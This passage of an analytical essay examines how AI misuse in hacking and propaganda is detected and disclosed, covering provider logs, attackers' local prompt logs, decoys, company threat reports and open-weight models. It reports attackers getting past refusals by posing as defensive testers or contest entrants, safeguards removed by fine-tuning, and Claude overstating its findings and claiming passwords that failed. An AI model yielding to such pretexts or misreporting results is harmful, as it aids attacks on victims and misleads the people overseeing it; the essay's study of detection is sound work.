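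More often, analysts have only code that a model may have written, and they have to judge it by its style. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a program that criminals planned to use in a mass attack. The program exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular server-management tool to skip the second login check, though it still needed a valid password. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI to find and exploit the flaw. The code had a textbook layout, many educational notes and an invented severity score. Google didn't believe the model was Gemini and didn't name another.

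Clues like these will probably become less useful. An attacker can delete the notes, or may have copied the code from someone else who used AI. AI-written code is also now so common in ordinary software that investigators who find it in malware learn little about how much the model contributed to the attack.

Comments in the code are more informative when they suggest what the attacker asked for. CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations, contains comments describing whole blocks of its code as unused. Google concluded that the attackers had probably asked a model for harmless filler to disguise the malicious part. A related program, LONGSTREAM, checks the computer's daylight saving status in 32 places, apparently also to disguise malicious code.

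Unlike most malware analysts, Google can also check Gemini's logs and Mandiant's casework. It doesn't explain why it ruled out Gemini in the login case, but it could have searched its own logs for similar code or requests, whereas an outside analyst would have had to ask Google to do so.

Combining logs with outside evidence also helps Google interpret what people do with Gemini. APT27, a hacking group that Google links to China, used Gemini to write software for managing a fleet of devices. From the logs alone, this could have passed for routine network administration. Google's analysts noticed that the software sent traffic through three relays, while a VPN usually uses one, and concluded that the group was probably building a network to hide where its attacks came from. They presumably had more reason to look closely because they already knew the group from earlier attacks.

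Google has also compared requests to Gemini with propaganda that appears online. It saw influence groups ask for help with articles and other material, but hadn't found the results in public. Google could have missed some of the material, especially if people had edited it before publishing it.

In response to PROMPTSPY, Google disabled the operators' assets, checked its app store for infected apps and protected Android phones against known versions. Few other companies could have done all of this. But Google's advantage is largely limited to its own products. Once it had ruled out Gemini in the login case, it had no obvious way to identify the model except to ask its competitors.

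### Prompt logs on criminals' own machines

The best evidence that doesn't depend on a provider comes from the attackers' computers. Programming agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave prompt logs on the machines where people run them. These local copies may well survive even when the provider deletes its own.

In August 2026, Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, published a study of such files. Talos says it collected "a significant corpus" but gives no total, and it doesn't explain how it got access to the machines. The amount of material differed greatly between cases:

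| Operator | What Talos recovered | What the files showed |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk emailer | 5 AI sessions | A system built to test tens of millions of email addresses |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester | 64 AI sessions | More than 500 commands run by the model, some against systems outside the apparent target |
| Chinese-speaking operator | 2 very long AI sessions | More than 4,200 actions by the model, some of which gave access to surveillance-camera recordings |
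| French-speaking password thief | Instructions for the AI, tools and stolen data, but no conversation | Data from 54 targets |

The files sometimes reveal more than a provider could see, because they are stored with the attacker's tools and results. The security tester, for example, had the model build a program for guessing passwords, and a log on the same machine recorded that the program had tried about 1.9 million passwords without success. In another case, an operator switched models partway through, and the recovered files covered the use of both models.

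The evidence also had important gaps. One Turkish-speaking operator had secretly installed cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers, with up to 582 of them connected at once. AI tools were present throughout the operator's servers, but none of the recovered conversations directly linked these tools to the mining software. Someone who found both on the same machine could easily have assumed a connection. The bulk emailer's logs contained drafts for a marketing campaign, but no proof that anyone had sent them.

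Even a complete log doesn't always show whether the user was a criminal. The Portuguese-speaking tester had a report from a security company and kept test spreadsheets, which suggests legitimate consulting. But the tester also tried passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that it didn't belong to the target, and Talos left the question open.

The Israeli security company Gambit Security used similar evidence to reconstruct a breach of Mexican government systems that began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. The attacker used Claude and ChatGPT and stole as much as 150 GB of data, including 195 million taxpayer records, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Gambit came across the attack while testing new ways to find hackers.

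Gambit gained access to the attacker's private servers. *How Durable* reports that Gambit obtained the standing instructions for Claude Code, a file listing what the agent was allowed to do, and the project's working folder. Gambit's Curtis Simpson spoke of thousands of detailed AI-written reports that identified which internal systems the attacker should target next. His figure refers to what the AI produced, and it is unclear how many files Gambit recovered. The attacker's identity remained unknown.

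Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. It is unclear from Anthropic's statement, as Security Boulevard reports it, whether the company had flagged any of the accounts before Gambit came forward. If it hadn't, Gambit, an outside firm, found a major breach that Anthropic's monitoring had missed, even though Anthropic had the prompts.

The security company Check Point monitored the servers where someone was developing malware called VoidLink, and used internal documents it found there to reconstruct how the developer had used AI. In another case, an AI agent started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed the whole operation to anyone who looked. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes how this gave researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an unusually complete view of the operation.

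The agent ran on DeepSeek. Unit 42 found that the operator had also configured four other Chinese models and briefly tested Western tools. OpenAI confirmed that it had refused some of the operator's requests and disabled a linked account, but the exposed files showed that the attacks went ahead with DeepSeek.

All of these discoveries depended on a mistake or a poorly secured server, so they probably overrepresent careless attackers. Talos acknowledges that "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts." A disciplined intelligence service would be more likely to encrypt or delete its logs. The sample doesn't show that most people who misuse AI are amateurs, or that most use programming agents, since other ways of using a model may leave fewer traces.

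*How Durable* mentions only that access to attackers' servers occurs in some cases, and expects AI to get better at hiding. The Talos collection suggests that such access is more common than the essay implies, but without a total we can't know by how much. The agent with the exposed file server was bad at hiding. Later agents may do better, because developers of hacking tools can fix such errors once researchers publicise them.

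Recovered logs could also help measure how much misuse providers miss, which providers can't easily measure alone. Suppose outside researchers recovered logs from 50 malicious accounts at one provider, and the provider found that it had already banned 30 of them. This would suggest a detection rate of about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. The estimate would apply only to attackers careless enough to leave logs, and the rate for skilled attackers would probably be lower. Still, the estimate would come from real misuse that the provider's classifiers hadn't selected. Talos doesn't report such a comparison.

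### Forums and decoys

Criminals also discuss AI with each other. Google has found sellers of modified models and a marketplace for AI hacking tools on underground forums. Researchers and security companies can follow much of this without a provider's help, which gives them an idea of what criminals want and how much they will pay.

Criminals' posts are weaker evidence of what works. Many posters are uninformed, sellers often offer poor tools for a quick profit, and skilled groups rarely post at all. *How Durable* cites a study by Dupont and colleagues of criminals' conversations from January to July 2025, which found general scepticism about AI's value for attacks. *How Durable* adds that this finding is probably outdated. The Talos files support that view, because several operators in them left nearly all their technical work to a model.

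The essay also predicts that forum users will move to private channels. Researchers may find it hard to tell when this happens, because a drop in public discussion could also mean that criminals have lost interest or no longer need advice.

A decoy, or honeypot, is a system that researchers deliberately leave open to attack to record what happens. Attacks may begin within hours. Microsoft reports a median of 5.3 hours between the start of a container, a common way to run software in the cloud, and the first attempt to exploit it. The security company Darktrace has caught malware in its decoys that it believes was written entirely by AI.

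Zenity Labs (2026) set up decoys that looked like unprotected AI servers. Between March and May 2026, three operators took them over and used them as the model behind their own tools. Two were running the public hacking frameworks Strix and HexStrike AI, and the third was using OpenAI's Codex agent to reverse-engineer web software. As long as these operators trusted the decoy, Zenity was in effect their model provider, so it could see their requests.

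The decoy can provide model-side evidence without a provider, and it could even catch people who would otherwise leave no provider log. But three cases in three months is a small sample, and it includes only people who looked for someone else's server to exploit. An attacker who pays for an account or owns suitable hardware has no reason to use the decoy.

*How Durable* suggests that decoys designed for AI agents could be a lasting source of detailed information. That seems plausible, because an agent has to interact with a system to attack it, whichever model it uses. But agents may learn to recognise decoys, and a spy with a specific target is unlikely to visit one.

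Decoys might eventually help with the open question in the Commission case. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) recorded 400 attacks on identical copies of a decoy, 100 by each of four models, all with the same instructions and control software. Recordings like these could show whether each model has recognisable habits, such as the order in which it tries attacks. If the habits are distinctive enough, victims might be able to infer the model from their own logs. But real attackers use different instructions and tools, which could easily affect the traffic more than the choice of model does.

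## What follows when few companies hold the records

If a model provider had searched its logs for the European Commission's web addresses, it might have identified the model behind the October attack. Nobody outside the company could have run that search, checked how its staff interpreted the results or forced it to publish the answer. Collecting records, interpreting them and deciding what to publish are separate activities, and a few companies can dominate one without dominating the others.

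In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a ChatGPT account, likely Russian, that wrote articles for African news websites. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. Only OpenAI had the prompts, but its investigation began with a lead from Meta. OpenAI also searched for Godsin in Norway's national research database and the university's library and found nothing. Anyone can repeat those searches, so outsiders could do much of the interpretation themselves.

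A remedy for one kind of concentration may do nothing about the others. An auditor who reads a sample of conversations in confidence can correct a company's interpretation without the public learning anything. Requiring companies to publish ban totals gives the public a number but no way to check what the companies counted. Giving more organisations copies of the logs would make the records less concentrated, but it would also reduce the privacy of everyone whose messages are in them.

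### The dependence argument

The worry about concentration comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most direct evidence that someone used AI to cause harm is in model-side logs.
2. A few companies hold those logs for the most widely used capable models.
3. Those companies largely choose what to disclose.
4. So what the public knows about AI misuse depends on those companies' choices.

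Providers' logs are usually the best evidence of what a model contributed to an attack, although the victims' systems are often better evidence of the harm. Investigators have managed without logs, but with limits. Talos and Gambit recovered prompts from attackers' own machines, but such prompts are mostly local copies of what a provider would have logged, and investigators get them only when attackers are careless. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded from code alone that criminals had used AI to find a software flaw, but it couldn't name the model from the code.

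The premise that few companies hold the logs is also debatable. Cloud hosts, resellers and Chinese developers have logs too, and people who run open-weight models themselves may leave no provider log at all. But a reseller that publishes nothing from its logs adds nothing to public knowledge. Some requests sent to other companies also end up with the same few. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed it almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and believed that the model was Moonshot's Kimi. DeepSeek relayed requests to Anthropic from an IT worker who was handling data from a Russian defence agency. Anthropic therefore had records of people who had not chosen to use Claude. The premise holds well for the leading closed models, but it will weaken if more misuse moves to open-weight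 ones.

The companies don't fully control what they disclose either. Courts can demand records, some laws require companies to report incidents, and an outsider like Gambit can prompt a company to respond in public. But most of these routes inform an authority rather than the public, and someone outside the company has to suspect that records exist before demanding them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a user who asked in May for help with a grant application to modify the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Without Anthropic's report, an outsider probably wouldn't have known to ask about the case.

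The conclusion is therefore mostly right, but it covers only what the public knows about AI's role in an attack, and it doesn't imply that the companies choose badly. The public has always relied on private companies for information about hacking, but malware is easy to copy, so those companies can check each other's readings. If Microsoft misreads a malicious file, CrowdStrike can examine the same file and disagree. A conversation log usually has one holder, who can't share it with competitors without exposing private messages, so a mistaken reading is much more likely to go uncorrected.

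### What the threat reports count

A threat report is a company's published account of misuse it found and stopped. OpenAI has published threat reports for about two and a half years, and has recently begun to publish cases separately instead of in collections. Its February 2026 report covers seven cases, and its June report covers two groups. In August it reported on the Cambodian scam network. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) came next and describes a supposed expert institute in Israel that Russian accounts promoted. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, covers two more influence operations.

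Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and a much longer one in September 2026. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and hacking groups, lists 37 groups from the September report but omits at least two, including the Russian espionage group GTG-20006. Google published AI threat reports in February and May 2026. Microsoft covers AI in its yearly security report and describes some campaigns separately, such as the hotel internet attacks in July.

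| Company | What it counts | Total operations found | How it chose its cases | Details that others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Views, followers and a score for the reach of influence campaigns | Not given | Little explanation | Websites, hashtags, invented names, screenshots of posts |
| Anthropic | Targets, accounts, messages and stolen records in each case | Not given; separate ban totals cover every kind of violation | "Most notable and novel" | Server addresses, web domains and app names for several cases |
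| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Mostly individual examples and techniques | Not given | Little explanation | Names of malware and of hacking groups that other analysts also follow |
| Microsoft | Security signals, blocked malware, risky sign-ins | Not given for AI misuse | Totals come from its telemetry, not from chosen cases | Attack methods in its accounts of single campaigns |

Nobody can add these figures together or use them to rank the companies. Comparisons are difficult even within one company. OpenAI says its evidence on scams is too fragmentary to compare them reliably. It can compare influence campaigns better, using the Breakout Scale, a published measure of impact that runs from 1 (lowest) to 6. The Godsin campaign scored at the low end of 4 because mainstream news sites had published its articles. OpenAI assigns the scores itself, but readers can look up many of the articles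 and judge whether they agree with the score.

Anthropic says its September cases are unusual, but a single case is enough to show what one person can now do. For example, a French-speaking activist used Claude, entirely through stolen API keys, to break into at least four websites and take about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

Anthropic writes that in most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeated this to support a broader point that old distinctions between attackers are weakening. But Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable and new, and highly automated attacks are both. The majority may reflect that selection, so it doesn't show whether most AI-assisted hacking works this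 way.

One passage on biology comes closer to a useful count because it gives the scope of the search and includes the harmless results. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't give the exact number with possible military uses or explain how it recognised institutions that were hiding their location.

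### Why more bans may not mean more misuse

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminal operations use a model each year. In the first year, the provider detects 10% of them and bans 100. It then improves its classifiers, detects 20% the next year and bans 200. Bans have doubled, but misuse hasn't changed. Other explanations fit the same ban figures equally well:

| Invented example | Operations | Share detected | Bans |
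|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, better detection | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, twice as much misuse | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, four times as much misuse and worse detection | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |

The number of bans is the number of operations multiplied by the detection rate, so anyone who knows the rate can calculate the number of operations from the bans. In the example, 100 divided by 0.10 and 200 divided by 0.20 both give 1,000. But the estimate of the rate has to be fairly accurate. If the provider knows only that it detected between 10% and 40% of operations in the second year, when it issued 200 bans, there could have been anywhere from 500 to 2,000 operations, and the provider couldn't tell whether misuse had halved or doubled.

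The company's choice of which cases to publish adds a second distortion. Suppose governments ran 20 of the 200 banned operations, and the company publishes its ten most interesting cases, eight of which are government operations. Someone who took the ten cases as typical would conclude that governments are behind 80% of misuse. Their share of the bans is 10%, and nobody knows their share of the 800 operations that the company missed.

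### The November 2025 espionage report

Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on November 13, 2025, and it became the most disputed AI threat report so far. The report describes a group, GTG-1002, that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state with high confidence. The group built software that divided attacks into small technical tasks and passed them to Claude Code. It also told Claude that the work was a defensive test by a legitimate security company. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

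Security specialists wanted evidence they could use or check. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators, which are technical details such as server addresses that let others recognise the same attacker. He added that the techniques were standard and that defenders could already detect them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value".

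Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to release them to the general public. Organisations without such an agreement therefore couldn't search their old network records for the attackers' servers. That search was probably the best use of the indicators, because the attackers' tools were so ordinary.

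Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for prompts, code samples and failures. She wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often humans had to step in. An article in SC Media noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it attributed the campaign to China and that no government had publicly confirmed the attribution at that point. Klein told CyberScoop that the targets suited China's Ministry of State Security, that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and that the operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said he couldn't reveal all of the evidence for the attribution.

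Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported criticism of the estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but published no formula. One of its worked examples allows a rough check: Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Measured by time, Claude's share would be between 86% and 99%. But this leaves out the time people spent building the attack software, which Klein called the hardest part and which was mostly human work. The estimate is plausible for the attacks themselves, but much less so for the whole project.

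Anthropic made a correction the next day that showed how little outsiders could check. Its online summary had originally said the AI made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a far lower rate. An engineer might have suspected the first figure was wrong, but only someone with the logs could correct it. Outside reporting could also add errors. CyberScoop's article said the group had breached at least 30 organisations, whereas Anthropic had said the group targeted roughly 30.

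The critics were right that the report gave most defenders little to act on. But they sometimes treated it as only an advertisement, even though Anthropic had included facts that made the attack look less impressive. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses some of the criticism. It includes indicators for several cases. For the dating-app studio, these are web domains, a server address, mobile app identifiers and ten brand names, among others. The report also names the Russian espionage group's malware on three operating systems and describes several groups' attack workflows stage by stage. It has much less of the raw material that Easterly wanted, and outsiders still can't read the conversations Anthropic used to judge how much the AI did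 by itself. It is unclear whether the criticism caused the change.

### What the companies gain and risk by publishing

*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, describes AI companies' threat reports as marketing. A report that ends with banned accounts and better safeguards reassures customers, and it can show politicians that a company can regulate itself. Forrester still defends the reports because they contain evidence nobody else has and because security companies are often secretive about attacks on themselves.

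The companies sometimes have a direct interest in a finding. OpenAI's June 2026 report first describes a group, probably working for Chinese provincial governments, that posted comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centres, and it benefits if people associate opposition to them with Chinese propaganda. To its credit, it called the underlying debate legitimate, gave the operation the lowest score on the Breakout Scale, reported that most posts got little or no engagement, and included screenshots of the posts. But if OpenAI had found a covert campaign in favour of data centres and left it out, nobody outside the company would know.

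The conflict of interest is stronger when a company accuses its competitors. Anthropic's September report includes a long section on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Developers often do this legitimately, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing it covertly with Claude through fake accounts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. In these cases, Anthropic is the alleged victim, a commercial rival of the accused and the holder of the main evidence. Most of the harm is to Anthropic's business, although the company argues that copied models lack Claude's safeguards and could help people do dangerous things.

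Anthropic's accusations have some outside support. In the same week, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory on distillation (2026). They named six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies have their own sources, but they may also have relied on the AI companies' records, so their accusations aren't necessarily independent of Anthropic's. Beijing rejected the agencies' accusations.

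OpenAI added its own accusation on September 30. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer, and links part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company had offered no hard evidence for that link.

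Together, these accounts make large-scale distillation by Chinese companies quite likely, but many of the details still rest on one company's interpretation. For example, Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of its own model to collect conversations and replay them through Claude. Anthropic could see from its logs that the replays surged as the trial was ending, but not why Xiaomi had offered the trial, unless Xiaomi's staff discussed the reason with Claude.

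Other findings are awkward for Anthropic, which published them. In a few of the dating-app conversations it sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic also reported that its biological safety classifier let through most of the work in two toxin projects. A company that cared only about its image would probably have left these details out.

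Providers also have reasons not to publish. Investigations take time (Anthropic needed ten days just to map the extent of the GTG-1002 campaign), and a published case can bring lawsuits or bad headlines. A provider that never looks for misuse, or never mentions it, may appear safer than one that finds and reports it. Critics who treat every report as an advertisement give providers another reason to stay silent.

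Attackers can also learn what to avoid from what companies publish. Two of the influence campaigns in OpenAI's February report tried to remove long dashes, which many readers now associate with AI text. On a Ghanaian website, the removal garbled one sentence. This clue was already widely known, but operators would presumably respond the same way to a more valuable one. A company therefore has a good reason to withhold some of its detection methods, though it could use the same reason to excuse withholding almost anything.

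The benefits of publishing findings are easier to demonstrate for other investigators. In August 2023, Meta publicly attributed a network of fake accounts called Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. In May 2024, OpenAI exposed a website that attacked Chinese dissidents and was linked to the network. A ChatGPT user later described a site that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI recognised the site's unusual name, "pro-Japan exhibition hall", from the logo of the website it had exposed. Because the earlier findings were public, outside researchers can follow the same connection.

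### The case for keeping records in few hands

One advantage of concentration is expertise. OpenAI's investigators noticed that one user in the June case called a set of social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood online discussions. A small company with the same logs might have no one who knew the term or remembered a similar case from two years earlier. Teams that see many cases also have more chances to learn which clues are misleading.

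A company with a lot of data can find connections that would not be visible in a smaller collection. Anthropic found that some of the fake accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggested that the three companies were buying access from the same intermediaries. If three separate providers had each received one company's traffic, each would have seen only an ordinary case of fake accounts.

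The strongest argument for leaving the records with few companies is privacy, because someone could steal, sell or misread each additional copy of a conversation. Anthropic says that some intermediaries saved their users' conversations with Claude without telling them, and that the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors and trained its models on them. The requests that other companies relayed to Claude also contained names, email addresses and company data. In these cases, spreading the records to more organisations mainly exposed users, and the public learned about it only because Anthropic investigated.

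These are good reasons to limit how many organisations collect and store conversations, but weaker reasons to let only those organisations interpret them. Specialist teams make mistakes, as the corrected request rate showed, and a second team could review a sample of cases on the provider's own systems without creating another copy of the conversations.

The privacy argument is even weaker for summary figures. A provider could publish how many operations it investigated, how it chose the cases it described and whether its detection methods had changed since the last report, without releasing any conversations. Outsiders would still have to trust the figures, but they could at least tell whether ten published cases came from a total of twelve or several thousand.

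## Open-weight models and misuse without a provider log

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without contacting the company that trained it. The company may know about the download, but not what the person later asks the model to do.

With a closed model, every request goes through an interface that the developer controls. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, this lets the developer check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. The developer can't do any of this with a copy that runs elsewhere. It can release an open model with a filter for harmful requests, but whoever runs the model can switch the filter off.

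A developer also can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testing found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because it doesn't control the copies people have already downloaded.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the Iranian state-backed group TEMP.Zagros had asked Gemini for help with a script. The script revealed the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, Google would not have received the script.

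In the other case, Gemini refused to look for weaknesses in a system that a China-linked hacker had broken into. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got useful answers, and began many later requests with the same excuse. A provider can search for a repeated excuse, but someone whose model never refuses doesn't need to give an excuse.

Users can change an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once one person has done this, others can download the altered copy. The copy may have a new name, so an investigator who finds it on a seized computer may struggle to tell which company's model it came from.

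### Open weights with a log

When the developer of an open model can't see how it is used, someone else may still have a log. Many people use open models through a company that runs them as a service, and that company can record prompts just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. The table shows how use of the same model can produce different records.

| Who runs the open model | Who may have the prompts | What the original developer sees |
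|---|---|---|
| The developer, through its own app or API | The developer | The requests, as with a closed model |
| Another company, as a service | That company | Usually nothing |
| The user, on a rented machine | The user; the rental company has the account and payment | Nothing |
| The user, on their own machine | The user | Nothing |

Only the last two rows describe self-hosting. Altered copies can appear in any row, since a company can sell access to a model whose safeguards someone has removed.

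LAMEHUG is malware that queries a language model during an attack. Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL and attributes it to APT28, a Russian state hacking group that used it against Ukraine. The program is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompts the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct for Windows commands that collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It then runs whatever commands the model returns and sends the results to the attackers.

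The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face, which distributes open models and also lets software send requests to them. Although Qwen's weights were open, the attackers did not run the model themselves. Alibaba, which developed Qwen, probably saw nothing, but Hugging Face, or a company that ran the model on its behalf, could have logged every request.

Such a log would have added little about the prompts, which analysts could already read in the malware. But the malware ran on victims' computers, so its requests would normally have come from their internet addresses. A log could have shown roughly how many machines were infected and when, and perhaps which organisations they belonged to. It would have helped less in identifying the attackers, because Google thinks the malware used stolen access tokens, which would have been traced to their rightful owners. Google's description of the case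 mentions no log from Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether one existed.

The ability to intervene also depends on who controls access to the model. Google found another experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code, and disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. With PROMPTSTEAL, only Hugging Face could have revoked the access tokens.

APT28 could have run Qwen on its own server instead of through Hugging Face, and the group would then have had the only log. It could not easily have hidden the model inside the malware, because 32 billion parameters take up about 64 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each.

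Investigators therefore can't tell from a model's name whether a log exists. If they learned that the European Commission's attackers had used DeepSeek, they would still have to find out whether it ran on DeepSeek's servers, another company's or the attackers' own.

### How much misuse has moved to open models

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of AI misuse that involves open models, let alone self-hosted ones. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) cites Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models require significant technical expertise and computing resources.

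This is one expert's judgement and is not based on a count. The reason given is plausible for self-hosted models but much weaker for open models that another company runs, since users of those need no special hardware. Analysts may also find it easier to recognise attacks that used Claude or ChatGPT, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish cases. The judgement is already old, as ARTEX, the free hacking framework that can work with either open or closed models, had only just appeared when it was made.

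Martin (2026) noted in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later discussed attacks by AI agents in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported that by November 24 the NCSC had observed a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents.

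The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." It named ARTEX as the main framework and listed five others. The agency's account supports the claim that open models now play a part in real attacks, and it is better evidence than a single analyst's impression because the agency hears from many victims and doesn't sell a model.

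But the quoted sentence combines two different situations. Prompts sent through a reseller of Claude still appear in Anthropic's logs, even if under the wrong name, while prompts to a self-hosted model don't appear in any provider's logs. The NCSC doesn't say how often attackers chose each. It also describes the activity as noisy and therefore easy to detect, and warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. Its observations probably cover careless users of public frameworks better than skilled groups with private tools.

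An attacker who chooses an open-weight model to save money doesn't necessarily host it themselves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on a simulated attack against a company network. One long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the other two. AISI based these figures on the prices that the developers charge on their own services, so an attacker who chose DeepSeek for its price could be one of DeepSeek's customers, with prompts on its servers. Investigators in London or Washington might have no practical way to obtain those prompts.

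Another approach is to measure how much ability an attacker gives up by using an open model instead of the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps an index of models' hacking ability. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open model on this index and matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the finding in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23. By that estimate, an attacker with a downloaded model had roughly the ability that the best closed models had offered in March or April.

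Other estimates differ somewhat:

| Who measured | Open model | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

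The last row, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is about general ability, so it doesn't contradict the longer estimates for hacking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking during most of 2025, which suggests that the gap has narrowed since. But the tests and models differ, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

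These tests indicate how long an ability remains available only through a company that can log its use, which at present is probably about half a year. They don't measure what attackers use. The half-year delay may matter little for much ordinary crime. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses exploited in the attacks it had seen were new, so an attacker could often manage with an older model.

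Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking ability caused alarm in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed.

A wave of serious software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it and that "fine" understated the coming turbulence. One example was an Epoch AI experiment with GLM-5.3 that produced a website that could steal files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, which is Lambert's main reason for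 thinking that new flaws don't lead directly to harm.

Lambert's argument works fairly well against predictions of catastrophe. Victims would notice widespread failures of hospitals or power grids whatever model caused them, so the absence of such failures is evidence against those predictions. It is much weaker evidence that criminals aren't using open models, because victims of ordinary crimes can rarely tell whether AI was involved. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, had already warned against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety.

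The combined evidence makes it likely that attackers used open models more in late 2026 than a year earlier. Much of this use may still have gone through companies that run the models as a service. The best way to check would be to recover more prompt logs from attackers' own machines, as Talos did.

### How reported misuse could fall while misuse grows

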